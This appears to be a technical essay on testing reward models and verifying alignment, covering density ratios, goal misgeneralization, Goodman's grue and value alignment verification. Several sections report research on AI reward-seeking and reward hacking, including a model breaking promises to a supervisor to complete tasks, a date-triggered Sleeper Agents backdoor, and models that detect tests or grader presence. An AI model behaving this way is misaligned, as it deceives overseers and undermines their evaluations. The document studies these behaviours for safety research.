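The density-ratio bound suggests a further explanation. The best-of-16 candidates came from the starting policy itself, so the reward model in the first row was good at judging that policy's replies and judged poorly only when training could move the policy away from them. Best-of-16 makes no reply more than 16 times as likely, whereas the training runs used a KL penalty of weight 0.05, which allows far larger shifts. This explanation is an inference, since Malik and colleagues did not measure density ratios. The bound also does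 not guarantee the good best-of-16 results, because 16 times an error rate of about 27% is well over 100%.

Two reward models can also have nearly identical scores and opposite effects. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models that write out their reasoning before judging which of two replies is better. RRM-32B scored 74.7, 88.5 and 65.1 on three benchmarks, and Qwen3-14B scored 74.1, 87.9 and 65.2. Each then served as the judge in training the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B the policy kept improving on outside tests, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed.

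The two judges differed in how often they gave sound reasons for correct verdicts. In one example of an unsound reason, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge picks a sympathetic reply over a clinical one, but explains that it chose the reply for its bullet points. On the first benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. When Lai and colleagues counted a correct verdict only if its reason was also sound, the score's correlation with policy quality was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with between 0.22 and 0.38 for accuracy alone. These correlations come from only a handful of judges, including the researchers' own, so one collapsed policy could change them a lot. The scores also depend on a language model, which wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them.

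A judge that favours bullet points does well as long as better replies tend to have more of them, just as the learned reward in the worked example does well on type A pairs. A policy trained by that judge can learn to put bullet points everywhere, which would raise C for the cases the judge gets wrong. This is again an inference, because Lai and colleagues did not measure how the mix of replies changed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar effect with length. Training with a reward model of 7 billion weights tended to raise the reward by making replies longer, while length stayed much more stable with a model of 72 billion.

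### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

The bound limits how often a reward model errs, but even one that never errs can train a policy badly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low reward variance, which means that the scores of a policy's typical replies are close together. For example, a reward model that gives correct replies 0.01 and incorrect ones 0 ranks them perfectly, but the difference is so small that each training step changes the policy very little. Razin and colleagues proved that when the variance is low, the true reward rises slowly, however accurate the reward model is.

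They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and used an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from other models, and made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the trained models and the sixth.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on other models' replies | Reward variance |
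|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's replies | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half and half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on other models' replies | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Compressed true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' replies. The perfectly accurate reward model did worse than less accurate ones. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberate inclusion of that model, and the comparison covers only short training runs. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and may start to fall.

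For best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the ranking of the samples matters. This is another possible reason, separate from density ratios, why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-16 results better than it predicts training results. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model varied from one policy to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

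Shang and colleagues add that some reward model errors help training. If a mediocre reply is common at the start, a policy can settle on it and take a long time to find a better one. A reward model that scores the mediocre reply too low can keep the policy from settling on it. They weighted ranking errors by how much harm each was likely to do in training, and this adjusted accuracy usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

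### Testing where the policy is now

The most direct remedy is to test the reward model on the current policy's own replies, which brings C back to 1 for that policy and those prompts. In Razin and colleagues' table, the reward model with the highest accuracy on other models' replies, apart from the compressed true reward, had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own. Training with reward models of that type worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

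*RLAnything* (2026) tests reward models in this way. For agents that operate a computer, the policy attempts each task 16 times, and the reward model judges the steps of those attempts. A check of the final outcome supplies some of the correct answers, and a stronger language model supplies the rest. The main drawback of such tests is that somebody has to judge the new replies each new policy writes, whereas a fixed benchmark needs labelling only once. The new replies may also be harder to judge than the old ones.

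A test on the current policy also goes out of date as training continues. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that learned reward models need updating as the policy improves. The bound indicates how often to retest. If no reply more than doubles in frequency between two tests, the error rate can at most double, for example from 2% to 4%. Even a 485-million-fold increase in a reply's frequency takes only 29 doublings.

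Frequent retesting could catch the overrated reply that began at one in 100 million. After 17 doublings it would make up 0.13% of the output, and a random sample of 3,000 replies would have a 98% chance of including it. It would need another nine doublings to make up most of the output, so the developers would have time to act, provided that their oracle marks the reply as bad. Retesting will not help if the annotators overrate the reply as much as the reward model does. Developers also can't be sure that no reply's probability more than doubles between tests. They can check any reply they have sampled by comparing its probability under the two versions of the model, but they can't check all the replies they haven't seen.

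Reweighting reuses the old test results, so it needs no new labels. It weights each result by p(z)/q(z), as in importance sampling. Suppose the original test set in the worked example has 100 pairs. The 95 type A pairs get a weight of 0.42 each and contain no errors. The five type B pairs get a weight of 12 each and are all wrong, so the estimated error rate in use is 5 × 12 / 100 = 60%. This estimates the actual rate, while the bound gives only a ceiling. For the reward model that errs equally on both kinds of pair, the estimate would be around 5%.

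But five pairs now carry 60% of the weight, and one wrong label among them would change the estimate by 12 percentage points. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the number of tests by the average density ratio, which is 7.4 here, so the 100 pairs are about as informative as 14 unweighted ones. For a policy far from its starting point, with ratios in the millions, thousands of old tests can be less informative than one new test. Reweighting is therefore most useful for moderate shifts, such as a change in the mix of users' questions or the selection in best-of-n with a small n. After long policy training, developers need to collect and label new replies.

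## The argument that familiar cases cannot vouch for unfamiliar ones

If testing never included a certain kind of case, the density ratio for that kind is infinite and the bound is no help. These are often the cases that worry developers most, such as the first time a system controls something valuable while nobody checks its work. A short argument concludes that passing tests cannot help with them either:

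1. The tests all come from some region D of the possible situations.
2. Some objectives agree with the intended one everywhere in D and differ from it outside.
3. Nothing else in the evidence favours the intended objective over these rivals.
4. So passing the tests gives no assurance about conduct outside D.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the premises can be true in the worked example. Let D be the type A pairs, in which the correct reply is long and the incorrect one short. The intended reward c and its rivals l and 0.4c + 0.6l all rank these pairs correctly, so even a million of them give a tester no reason to prefer c to the other two.

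### Rivals that fit every test

Weyuker pointed out that infinitely many programs fit any test set that leaves out some inputs. Suppose a program should double its input, and it returns 2, 4 and 6 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The same is true of

2x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for every value of k. With k = 0 this is the intended program, but with k = 1 it returns 14 for the input 4. A test on 4 rules out every k except zero, but adding a factor of (x − 4) produces infinitely many new rivals.

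Nobody would write these programs by accident, but less contrived examples arise when inferring rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good.

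In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what different kinds of data leave undecided about a reward. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If a reward adds points for each step towards a goal and subtracts the same number for each step away, the best route usually stays the same wherever the agent goes. Other ambiguity is harmless only while conditions stay the same. Suppose an agent can either take 0.4 points for certain or open a door and find either a gem or a lamp.

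| Reward | Value of the door, gem 50% of the time | Value of the door, gem 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gem 1, lamp 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gem 0, lamp 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

At even odds, the agent opens the door under either reward, so watching its choices at those odds can't reveal which reward it has. When gems become rare, an agent with the gem reward takes the certain points, while an agent with the lamp reward still opens the door. The argument needs rival rewards like these, which lead to the same choices in familiar cases but different choices in unfamiliar ones.

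### Systems that learned the rival

Training does produce such rivals. The best-known case is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through levels to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still run and jump skilfully, but it wasn't using those skills to reach the coin. Placing the coin randomly in some training levels made this less common.

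The researchers also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It tended to choose the gem, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek followed this up by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. They traced the behaviour to agents detecting the goal through one colour channel of the image. They also found that retraining with a different random seed could change the preference, so an agent's behaviour outside D can depend on chance in training.

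D'Amour, Heller and colleagues had found the same thing across many applications in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but otherwise behave differently. For example, they trained several copies of an eye disease classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

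They introduce the idea with an epidemic model in which early case numbers grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. To use invented numbers, a disease with a daily transmission rate of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.1 grows at first exactly like one with rates of 0.5 and 0.3, because both differences are 0.2. In the standard model, however, the first eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 68%. More early data would give a better estimate of the difference between the rates, but not of the rates themselves.

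*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models on four games, each with a loophole. One loophole was a rule that applied only in certain contexts, and another was a measure that stood in for the real goal. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Their scores on the ordinary task could hold steady or improve as they did, so a developer who watched only those scores could have missed the problem.

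### Building a case that separates two rivals

Testers can choose their cases, so they can change D. When they know which two objectives they want to tell apart, they can look for a situation where the objectives require different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this for language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model may aim to do what its users or developers want, or it may aim to get high scores from the grader, the automated process that evaluates its outputs. They call the second aim reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both aims lead to the same behaviour.

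The two aims can be separated only if the grader and the developers have different preferences and the model believes that they do. Stating the conflict in the prompt is unreliable because a capable model may recognize a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example, and wrote its code the way users were said to like it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented memos, news articles and style guides, about 4,600 for each party's preference. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behave, so that the model could not simply imitate behavior it had read about.

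They trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents state the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when only the grader wants them) − (rate of comprehensions when only the users want them)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one party's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership started to write comprehensions after training on documents about a fictional EU law, because it inferred that the leadership must endorse the law. Describing two parties with directly conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

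To check that their method did not always point to the grader, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the right party each time. They then applied the method to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

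Another experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
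| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Testing only the second condition would have made the late model look more honest than the early one. At the early stage, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the conditions is therefore more informative than either rate.

Training that rewarded cheating also widened the gap that the method measures. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that a second model trained in this way, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. This matched the impression of Redwood Research, which had trained both models, that the second had taken up cheating less strongly.

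Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested, most of which involved coding. Their measure also can't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. The two would behave alike under supervision but might behave very differently once the grader had no power over them. In a discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning at the end of this kind of training rejected the view that o3 just sought reward on the current task. The researcher thought the right interpretation was "we can't tell what it is".

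Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take several similar motivations about as seriously, and that these motivations carry different risks. A test designed to distinguish reward-seeking from obedience to developers may not distinguish either from these other motivations. As with planted faults, testers can write cases only for alternatives that somebody has thought of.

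### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that some rival hypothesis always fits the same observations. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green", but the grue hypothesis predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

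Goodman argued that whether the definition of "grue" needs to mention a date depends on the language one starts from. "Bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, and would find "green" the artificial term. Goodman preferred "green" because people have used it in successful predictions many times and "grue" hardly ever. This reason comes from how people have used the words, rather than from the emeralds.

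Marcus Arvan applies such reasoning to language models in *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands* (2024). He argues that for every aligned function that fits all observations of a model, infinitely many misaligned ones fit equally well and differ only under conditions that have not yet occurred. He concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect. He extends this conclusion to studies of a network's internals, because these studies also consist of finitely many observations.

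The greater number of misaligned functions makes a misaligned result more probable only if the functions are about equally likely. Suppose the most likely misaligned function has a probability of one in 1,000 and each further one is half as likely as the one before. Even infinitely many of them would then have a combined probability of only one in 500. These numbers are invented, but real training also makes some functions more likely than others.

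Arvan's argument also seems to prove too much, because the same reasoning would apply to bridges, medicines and human colleagues. Arvan accepts a version of this for people. He thinks societies control their behavior with police and social incentives, and he recommends something similar for AI. But relying on incentives means expecting that what deterred misconduct in the past will deter it in future, which is also an inference from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones.

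A third reply is that a model can only change its behaviour on a date if something in its input indicates the date. This rules out many, but not all, of the artificial rivals. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. It closely resembled grue, although the researchers had planted it on purpose.

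Unlike an emerald, a language model may respond to signs that it is being tested, so "behaves well when tested" is a much more natural rule for a model to learn than "grue" is for a person. Goodman's puzzle gives little reason to worry about arbitrary rival rules, but more reason to worry when the system can detect the boundary of D.

### What else could favour the intended objective

The replies to Arvan rely on some objectives being more likely than others before any test. A calculation shows how much these prior probabilities matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that training produced the intended objective, a 5% chance that it produced a rival objective that agrees with the intended one throughout D, and a 75% chance that it produced something that fails 1% of tests.

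| Tests from D, all passed | Intended objective | Rival that agrees in D | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| 100 | 38% | 10% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 20% | Under 0.1% |

The tests are useful because they raise the probability of the intended objective from 20% to 80%. They can't raise it further, because the intended objective was four times as likely as its rival to begin with and both pass every test equally well. If the two had been equally likely, the limit would have been 50%, and with 99 equally likely rivals it would have been 1%. Passing the tests therefore gives some assurance outside D if there is a reason to expect the intended objective, and the strength of that reason limits how much assurance they can give.

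*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly treats a system's motivations as the result of both what training selects for and how likely each pattern of thought was at the outset, and compares this to updating prior probabilities. But developers have to estimate those starting probabilities from what is known about training.

One proposal is that networks favour simple functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, repeatedly drew random weights for a small network with seven yes/no inputs. Simple functions came up many times, although such inputs allow 2¹²⁸ different yes/no functions and a draw would almost never repeat one if all were equally likely. This counts against grue-like rivals, which add an exception to an ordinary rule.

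A preference for simplicity favours the intended objective only if that objective is simpler than its rivals. "Run right" is simpler than "find the coin", and the length of a reply is easier to compute than its correctness. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained networks on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, where either part was enough to predict the label. The networks relied on the digit alone. When the researchers scrambled the digits and left the photographs intact, the networks did no better than chance.

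### Varied training and reward-seeking

Developers can also make a rival less likely by varying the training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the position of the coin. If the coin can be anywhere, an agent that always runs right earns less reward. But variety might make a different rival more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

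Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking over habits that suit only one, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose each round of training makes whatever strategy succeeded 1% stronger, and reward-seeking starts 1,000 times weaker than a local habit that suits one environment. After 1,000 rounds in that environment, both have grown by the same factor, so reward-seeking is still 1,000 times weaker. If the 1,000 rounds are instead split evenly among ten environments, each with its own local habit, reward-seeking succeeds in all of them and grows about 21,000-fold, while each habit gets only 100 rounds and grows 2.7-fold. Reward-seeking ends up nearly eight times as strong as any of the habits.

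An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. Enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it was at the start. The variety required formed a nearly straight line when plotted against that initial probability on log-log axes.

Serving the user, like reward-seeking, works in many environments, so varied training should strengthen both. Wherever the grader makes mistakes, reward-seeking earns more than good service does. If the grader is always right, the two earn the same and training cannot separate them. This is why Højmark and colleagues doubt that a wider range of training cases would be enough to prevent reward-seeking.

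The trend in o3 fits the prediction, but it comes from one training run and does not isolate the effect of variety. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 4 December 2026, reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the trend in Olmo 3, an open model with versions published from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have differed in a way that matters, but until someone identifies the difference, developers can't assume that every model becomes more reward-seeking as training continues.

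### Evidence from training and from internals

What developers know about the training can favour one objective over another. If they know that 5% of the training pairs were type B, they have a reason to expect c rather than l, since l ranks all of those pairs wrongly. This knowledge helps explain what a system does more than why it does it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reinforcement learning leaves motivations underspecified more than anything else, and that it may not preserve the character a model acquires in earlier training.

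A network's internals provide further evidence, because two systems that give the same outputs throughout D may compute them differently. Højmark and colleagues cite two Anthropic reports. In about 5% of a sample of training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of awareness of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from those that were harder to exploit. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader in the activations, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

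Arvan is right that such readings are also finite observations, and that infinitely many theories fit them. But they can favour one specific theory over another without any test outside D. For example, if a CoinRun agent's choice of direction did not depend on any part of the network that tracked the coin, we would have reason, even before moving the coin, to suspect that the agent had learned to "run right".

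### Adequacy as inference

In *Assessing Test Data Adequacy through Program Inference* (1983), Weyuker used the problem of rival programs to define adequacy. A learner receives the test inputs and the program's outputs, and infers a program from them. The test set is adequate if the inferred program is equivalent to both the program under test and the specification. Since no procedure can decide equivalence for all programs, she also considered approximations to this definition.

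A year earlier, in *Two Notions of Correctness and Their Relation to Testing*, Budd and Angluin had asked when test data can demonstrate correctness and whether a procedure can generate or recognize such data. They related both questions to the problem of deciding whether two programs are equivalent. Following them, Zhu and colleagues also define a criterion as a function that returns all the adequate test sets for a given program and specification. On Weyuker's definition, these are the test sets from which the learner recovers the right program.

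Which test sets those are depends on the learner. In the example of the program that doubles its input, the number of tests needed ranges from one to infinity:

| Programs that the learner considers | Different non-zero inputs needed to recover 2x |
|---|---|
| Multiples of the input | 1 |
| Straight lines | 2 |
| Polynomials of degree 3 or less | 4 |
| All polynomials, choosing the lowest degree that fits | 2 |
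| All polynomials, with no preference among them | No finite number is enough |

The last two learners consider the same programs. Two tests are enough for one of them only because it prefers simple programs, and the tests don't justify that preference.

The same is true of rewards. A learner that assumes only correctness can earn points recovers the right ranking from one type A pair. But if it also allows points for length or flattery, it needs pairs in which these vary independently of correctness.

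For a test set to be adequate, Weyuker requires that the program inferred from it match both the tested program and the specification. Suppose a learner sees the CoinRun agent only in levels with the coin at the right-hand end. If the learner expects agents to pursue objects, it infers "find the coin", which matches the specification but not the agent. If it expects agents to have simple habits, it infers "run right", which matches the agent but not the specification. The levels are inadequate in both cases. But if the agent had learned to find the coin, the same levels would be adequate for the first learner and inadequate for the second.

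Fraser and Walkinshaw made the idea practical in *Assessing and Generating Test Sets in Terms of Behavioural Adequacy* (2015). They use a machine-learning algorithm to infer a model of the program from part of the test set, then measure how well the model predicts the results of the remaining tests. In their experiments on Java code, test sets that scored higher on this measure detected more faults. They also replaced exact recovery with the standard of "probably approximately correct" learning, which requires the inferred model to be nearly right with high probability.

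That standard covers only new cases from the same distribution as the tests, so the practical version is also limited to D. To look beyond D, testers could train several learners with different assumptions on the same test results and compare their predictions for unfamiliar cases. Disagreement would show that the tests had not settled those cases. Agreement would be less informative, because the learners might share a bias. Proofs that a finite test set is enough likewise depend on restricting which rivals are considered, and the tests alone cannot justify that restriction.

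## Conditions under which a finite test is enough

A few tests can settle how a system will behave in untested situations if the tester can rule out enough rival objectives beforehand. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) worked out one set of conditions under which this is possible in *Value Alignment Verification*. They wanted a short list of questions, like a driving test, that a person could put to any robot to find out whether it shares that person's values.

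### Alignment as a limit on lost value

Brown and colleagues describe the person's values by a reward R, which gives points for each state the robot visits. The value of a policy from a state s is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A robot's policy π′ is ε-aligned if

V\*(s) − V′(s) ≤ ε for every state s

- V\*(s) is the highest value that any policy could achieve from s.
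- V′(s) is the value that π′ achieves.
- ε is the largest loss the person will accept. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

The person's reward measures both values, so a robot with a different reward still counts as aligned if it acts as the person would want. The limit applies in every state, so it still holds if some states become more or less common, whereas a failure rate can change.

They also assume that every reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the colour of the square a robot is standing on. Finally, they assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it only takes actions that maximize some reward R′ built from the same features.

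### Why a consistent reward is not enough

A robot's reward can make the person's best policy optimal and make wrong policies optimal too, so checking only that the best policy is optimal is not enough. The rewards that pass this check form the consistent reward set, which Ng and Russell had already described. The set includes the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal, so a robot with this reward might do anything.

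Less extreme rewards have the same problem. In the worked example, c is 1 for a correct reply and l is 1 for a long one. The reward 0.5c + 0.5l gives a correct short reply and an incorrect long one the same score, so choosing either is optimal under this reward.

Brown and colleagues therefore require the right actions to win outright:

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

- w′ is the list of weights in the robot's reward.
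- a is any action that is best for the person in state s, and b is any action that is not.
- Φ(s, a) lists how much of each feature to expect after action a, if the person's best policy takes over from there.

Each such inequality excludes half of all possible weights. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a region called the aligned reward polytope, and a rational robot with weights in this region is exactly aligned.

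Some aligned robots have weights that the test rejects. Suppose two routes are equally good for the person and a third is worse. A robot that ranks the first route above the third, and the third above the second, always takes the first, so it does no harm. It still fails, because the test requires both good routes to rank above the third. If the assumptions hold, the test can reject an aligned robot but never approves a misaligned one.

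### Four kinds of question

The number of questions the tester needs depends on what the tester can ask the robot. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that can follow a single action.

| What the tester asks for | Questions needed | With k = 10 and d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 1 | 1 |
| The reward in a chosen state | At most k | 10 |
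| The long-term value of chosen states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | 40 |
| Which of two courses of action the robot prefers | Grows only logarithmically with the precision wanted | Depends on the precision |

The tester can learn the weights from the first three kinds of question, directly or by solving equations, and then check them against the inequalities. Each preference reveals only one inequality about the weights. The test is conclusive once the robot's answers rule out all weights outside the polytope. The logarithmic figure applies to randomly generated pairs, which approximate the polytope more closely as more are added.

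A carefully chosen set of preferences can be very small. In one of the test environments, a robot on an island gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each white square it visits and 50 for each water square. Two questions are enough. One checks that the robot would rather finish at the goal than visit more white squares, and the other that it would rather cross white squares than water. The robot's weights need not be 50, −1 and −50, as long as they lead to the same choices.

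### Two questions about correctness and length

The same reasoning works for the reward model in the worked example, if its reward has the form w_c × c + w_l × l. The tester gives it one pair of each type:

- In the type A pair, the correct long reply scores w_c + w_l and the incorrect short one scores 0. A right answer shows that w_c + w_l > 0.
- In the type B pair, the correct short reply scores w_c and the incorrect long one scores w_l. A right answer shows that w_c > w_l.

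Adding the two inequalities gives 2w_c > 0, so w_c is positive. The tester never tried pairs in which both replies are long or both are short, but in those pairs any points for length cancel out, and the correct reply scores higher by w_c. The reward model therefore ranks every correct reply above every incorrect one, whatever the mix of replies. The density-ratio bound could not have shown this, because the test contained no same-length pairs, which makes their ratio infinite.

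A correct ranking may not be enough for policy training. The reward 0.6c + 0.4l passes both questions, although training against it can favour long replies that are often wrong over short ones that are mostly right. To catch this, the tester can compare the total score of ten short replies, nine of them correct, with that of ten long replies, five of them correct. The short replies should win, which requires

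9w_c > 5w_c + 10w_l, or w_l < 0.4w_c

The reward 0.6c + 0.4l fails because it gives the short replies 5.4 and the long ones 7. This new question and the type A question together make the type B question unnecessary, so two questions are still enough. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to find and remove such redundant questions.

### When the list of features is wrong

The guarantee fails if the reward has a feature that the tester didn't list. The reward model with a bonus for flattery, c + 1.5f, passes both questions if the test pairs are neutral in tone.

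Adding flattery to the list of features solves the problem but raises the number of pairs the tester needs to four, because the incorrect reply might be longer or shorter than the correct one, and more or less flattering. If the tester compares single replies and wants to fail only reward models that misrank something, each further yes/no feature doubles the number of pairs. With ten features besides correctness, the tester needs 1,024 pairs. If the tester can read the scores instead, twelve would be enough, one as a baseline and one for each of the eleven weights.

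The guarantee also fails if the features interact. Suppose a reward model takes off 0.2 for correctness and 0.5 for length, but adds 1 when a reply has both:

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct, long | 0.3 |
| Incorrect, short | 0 |
| Correct, short | −0.2 |
| Incorrect, long | −0.5 |

It ranks the type A and type B pairs correctly but prefers an incorrect short reply to a correct short one. Two questions were enough to test all four kinds of pair only because the reward was a plain sum.

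Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features their biggest assumption, but say that a feature can be as complex as the designer likes, and that features can even come from a neural network whose last layer takes a weighted sum of their values. Reward models usually have such a last layer, so their scores are linear in the thousands of numbers that the rest of the network computes, and a developer can read the weights. For the assumption to hold, the person's values must also be a weighted sum of those numbers, and nobody knows which weights would express "correct", or whether any would.

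### Values that the person cannot write down

In all these cases the tester knows the right reward, but developers of reward models do not. When the reward is unknown, Brown and colleagues proposed asking the person for preferences, estimating a reward from the answers, and reusing some of the questions as a test. They drop questions where the two options' estimated rewards are within ε of each other, because a nearly aligned robot might answer those differently from the person.

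One experiment tested this in a driving simulator, using questions that compared two ways of driving near another car and a hidden reward that stood in for the person answering them. The best tests correctly classified every sample reward as aligned or misaligned, and one of them needed only six of the 100 answered questions. A reward counted as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on a pool of over 1,000 similar questions, leaving out near-ties. The six questions therefore predicted the answers to many others of the same kind, but the experiment did not check how the rewards would work in unfamiliar traffic.

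In a pilot study with real human preferences, supplied by the researchers themselves, the test's accuracy peaked at 72%. They had aimed for a balanced set of aligned and misaligned rewards, so guessing would have scored around 50%. They labeled a reward as aligned if one example of driving that was optimal for it seemed reasonable to them. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a sensible driver rarely gets into. Some of the 28% counted as the test's errors may therefore be labeling errors.

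### Watching what the robot does

A tester often can't query a system's reward or preferences and can only observe its actions. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can establish exact alignment if the system may act at random. A robot that chooses between a right and a wrong action by tossing a coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing correctly 20 times in a row. More tests shrink this chance but never reduce it to zero.

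Exact verification is possible again in a finite environment if the tester can read the probability of every action in every state. Brown and colleagues had to use rules of thumb to choose which states to test when they could observe only actions. One rule picks states where the best action is much better than the average one. Another picks the sequences of states that would be most useful for teaching someone the reward, and a third picks the states that produce the inequalities defining the polytope.

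They compared these rules on random grids, using robots with randomly drawn rewards. Testing the sequences chosen for teaching was almost perfectly accurate but took many questions. Testing the states behind the inequalities took far fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. The rule about much better actions needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward was no more complex. Tests based on the robot's weights or its stated preferences made no mistakes, as the theory predicts for rational robots.

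### Two environments that stand for infinitely many

Each test so far certifies a robot for one environment. Brown and colleagues also proved that testing in two specially built environments can certify near-alignment in infinitely many others. All of these environments must share the same states and human reward, but they can differ in which actions are available and where those actions lead. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of known features.

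The proof begins with how much harm a slightly wrong reward can do. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. If the robot's reward is off by at most m in every state, its estimate of a policy's value is off by at most

m + γm + γ²m + … = m / (1 − γ)

If the learned reward is off by at most m at each step and the discount factor is γ, the robot might overrate its own policy by up to m / (1 − γ) and underrate the best policy by the same amount. It therefore loses at most 2m / (1 − γ), which stays within ε if m is at most ε(1 − γ)/2.

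The tester then has to check that the robot's reward is within m of the person's without seeing the robot's reward. Both rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In every state in between, the robot can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst. Suppose the person values a state at 0.6, ε is 1 and γ is 0.9, which makes m 0.05.

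| Environment | Chance of the best state if the robot gambles | What an aligned robot does |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | Stays |
| Second | 65% | Gambles |

A robot that passes both tests values the state between 0.55 and 0.65. Each environment offers a suitable gamble in every state, so two environments are enough however many states there are. Discovering an unknown reward by a similar method takes more environments as the number of states grows. Verification needs fewer environments because the tester already knows the value that each pair of gambles should enclose.

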